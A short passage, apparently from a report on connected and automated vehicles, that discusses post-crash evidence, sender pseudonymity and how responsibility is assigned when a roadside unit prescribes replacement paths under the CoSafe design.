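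Investigators would also need to find out which data caused the braking. This requires records from the ego vehicle and probably from the sender, which uses a pseudonym to protect its identity. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium calls for audit trails that balance anonymity with the need for evidence after a crash, but its white paper lists this conflict as unsolved.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when the sender decides what the car should do. In *CoSafe* (2026), a research design for automated cars, each car sends its planned path to a roadside unit, which returns a replacement path to any car it classifies as unsafe. This is what the engineering body SAE calls prescriptive cooperation, in which the receiving cars follow the prescribed actions. A car that braked to follow its replacement path would be carrying out the roadside unit's decision.
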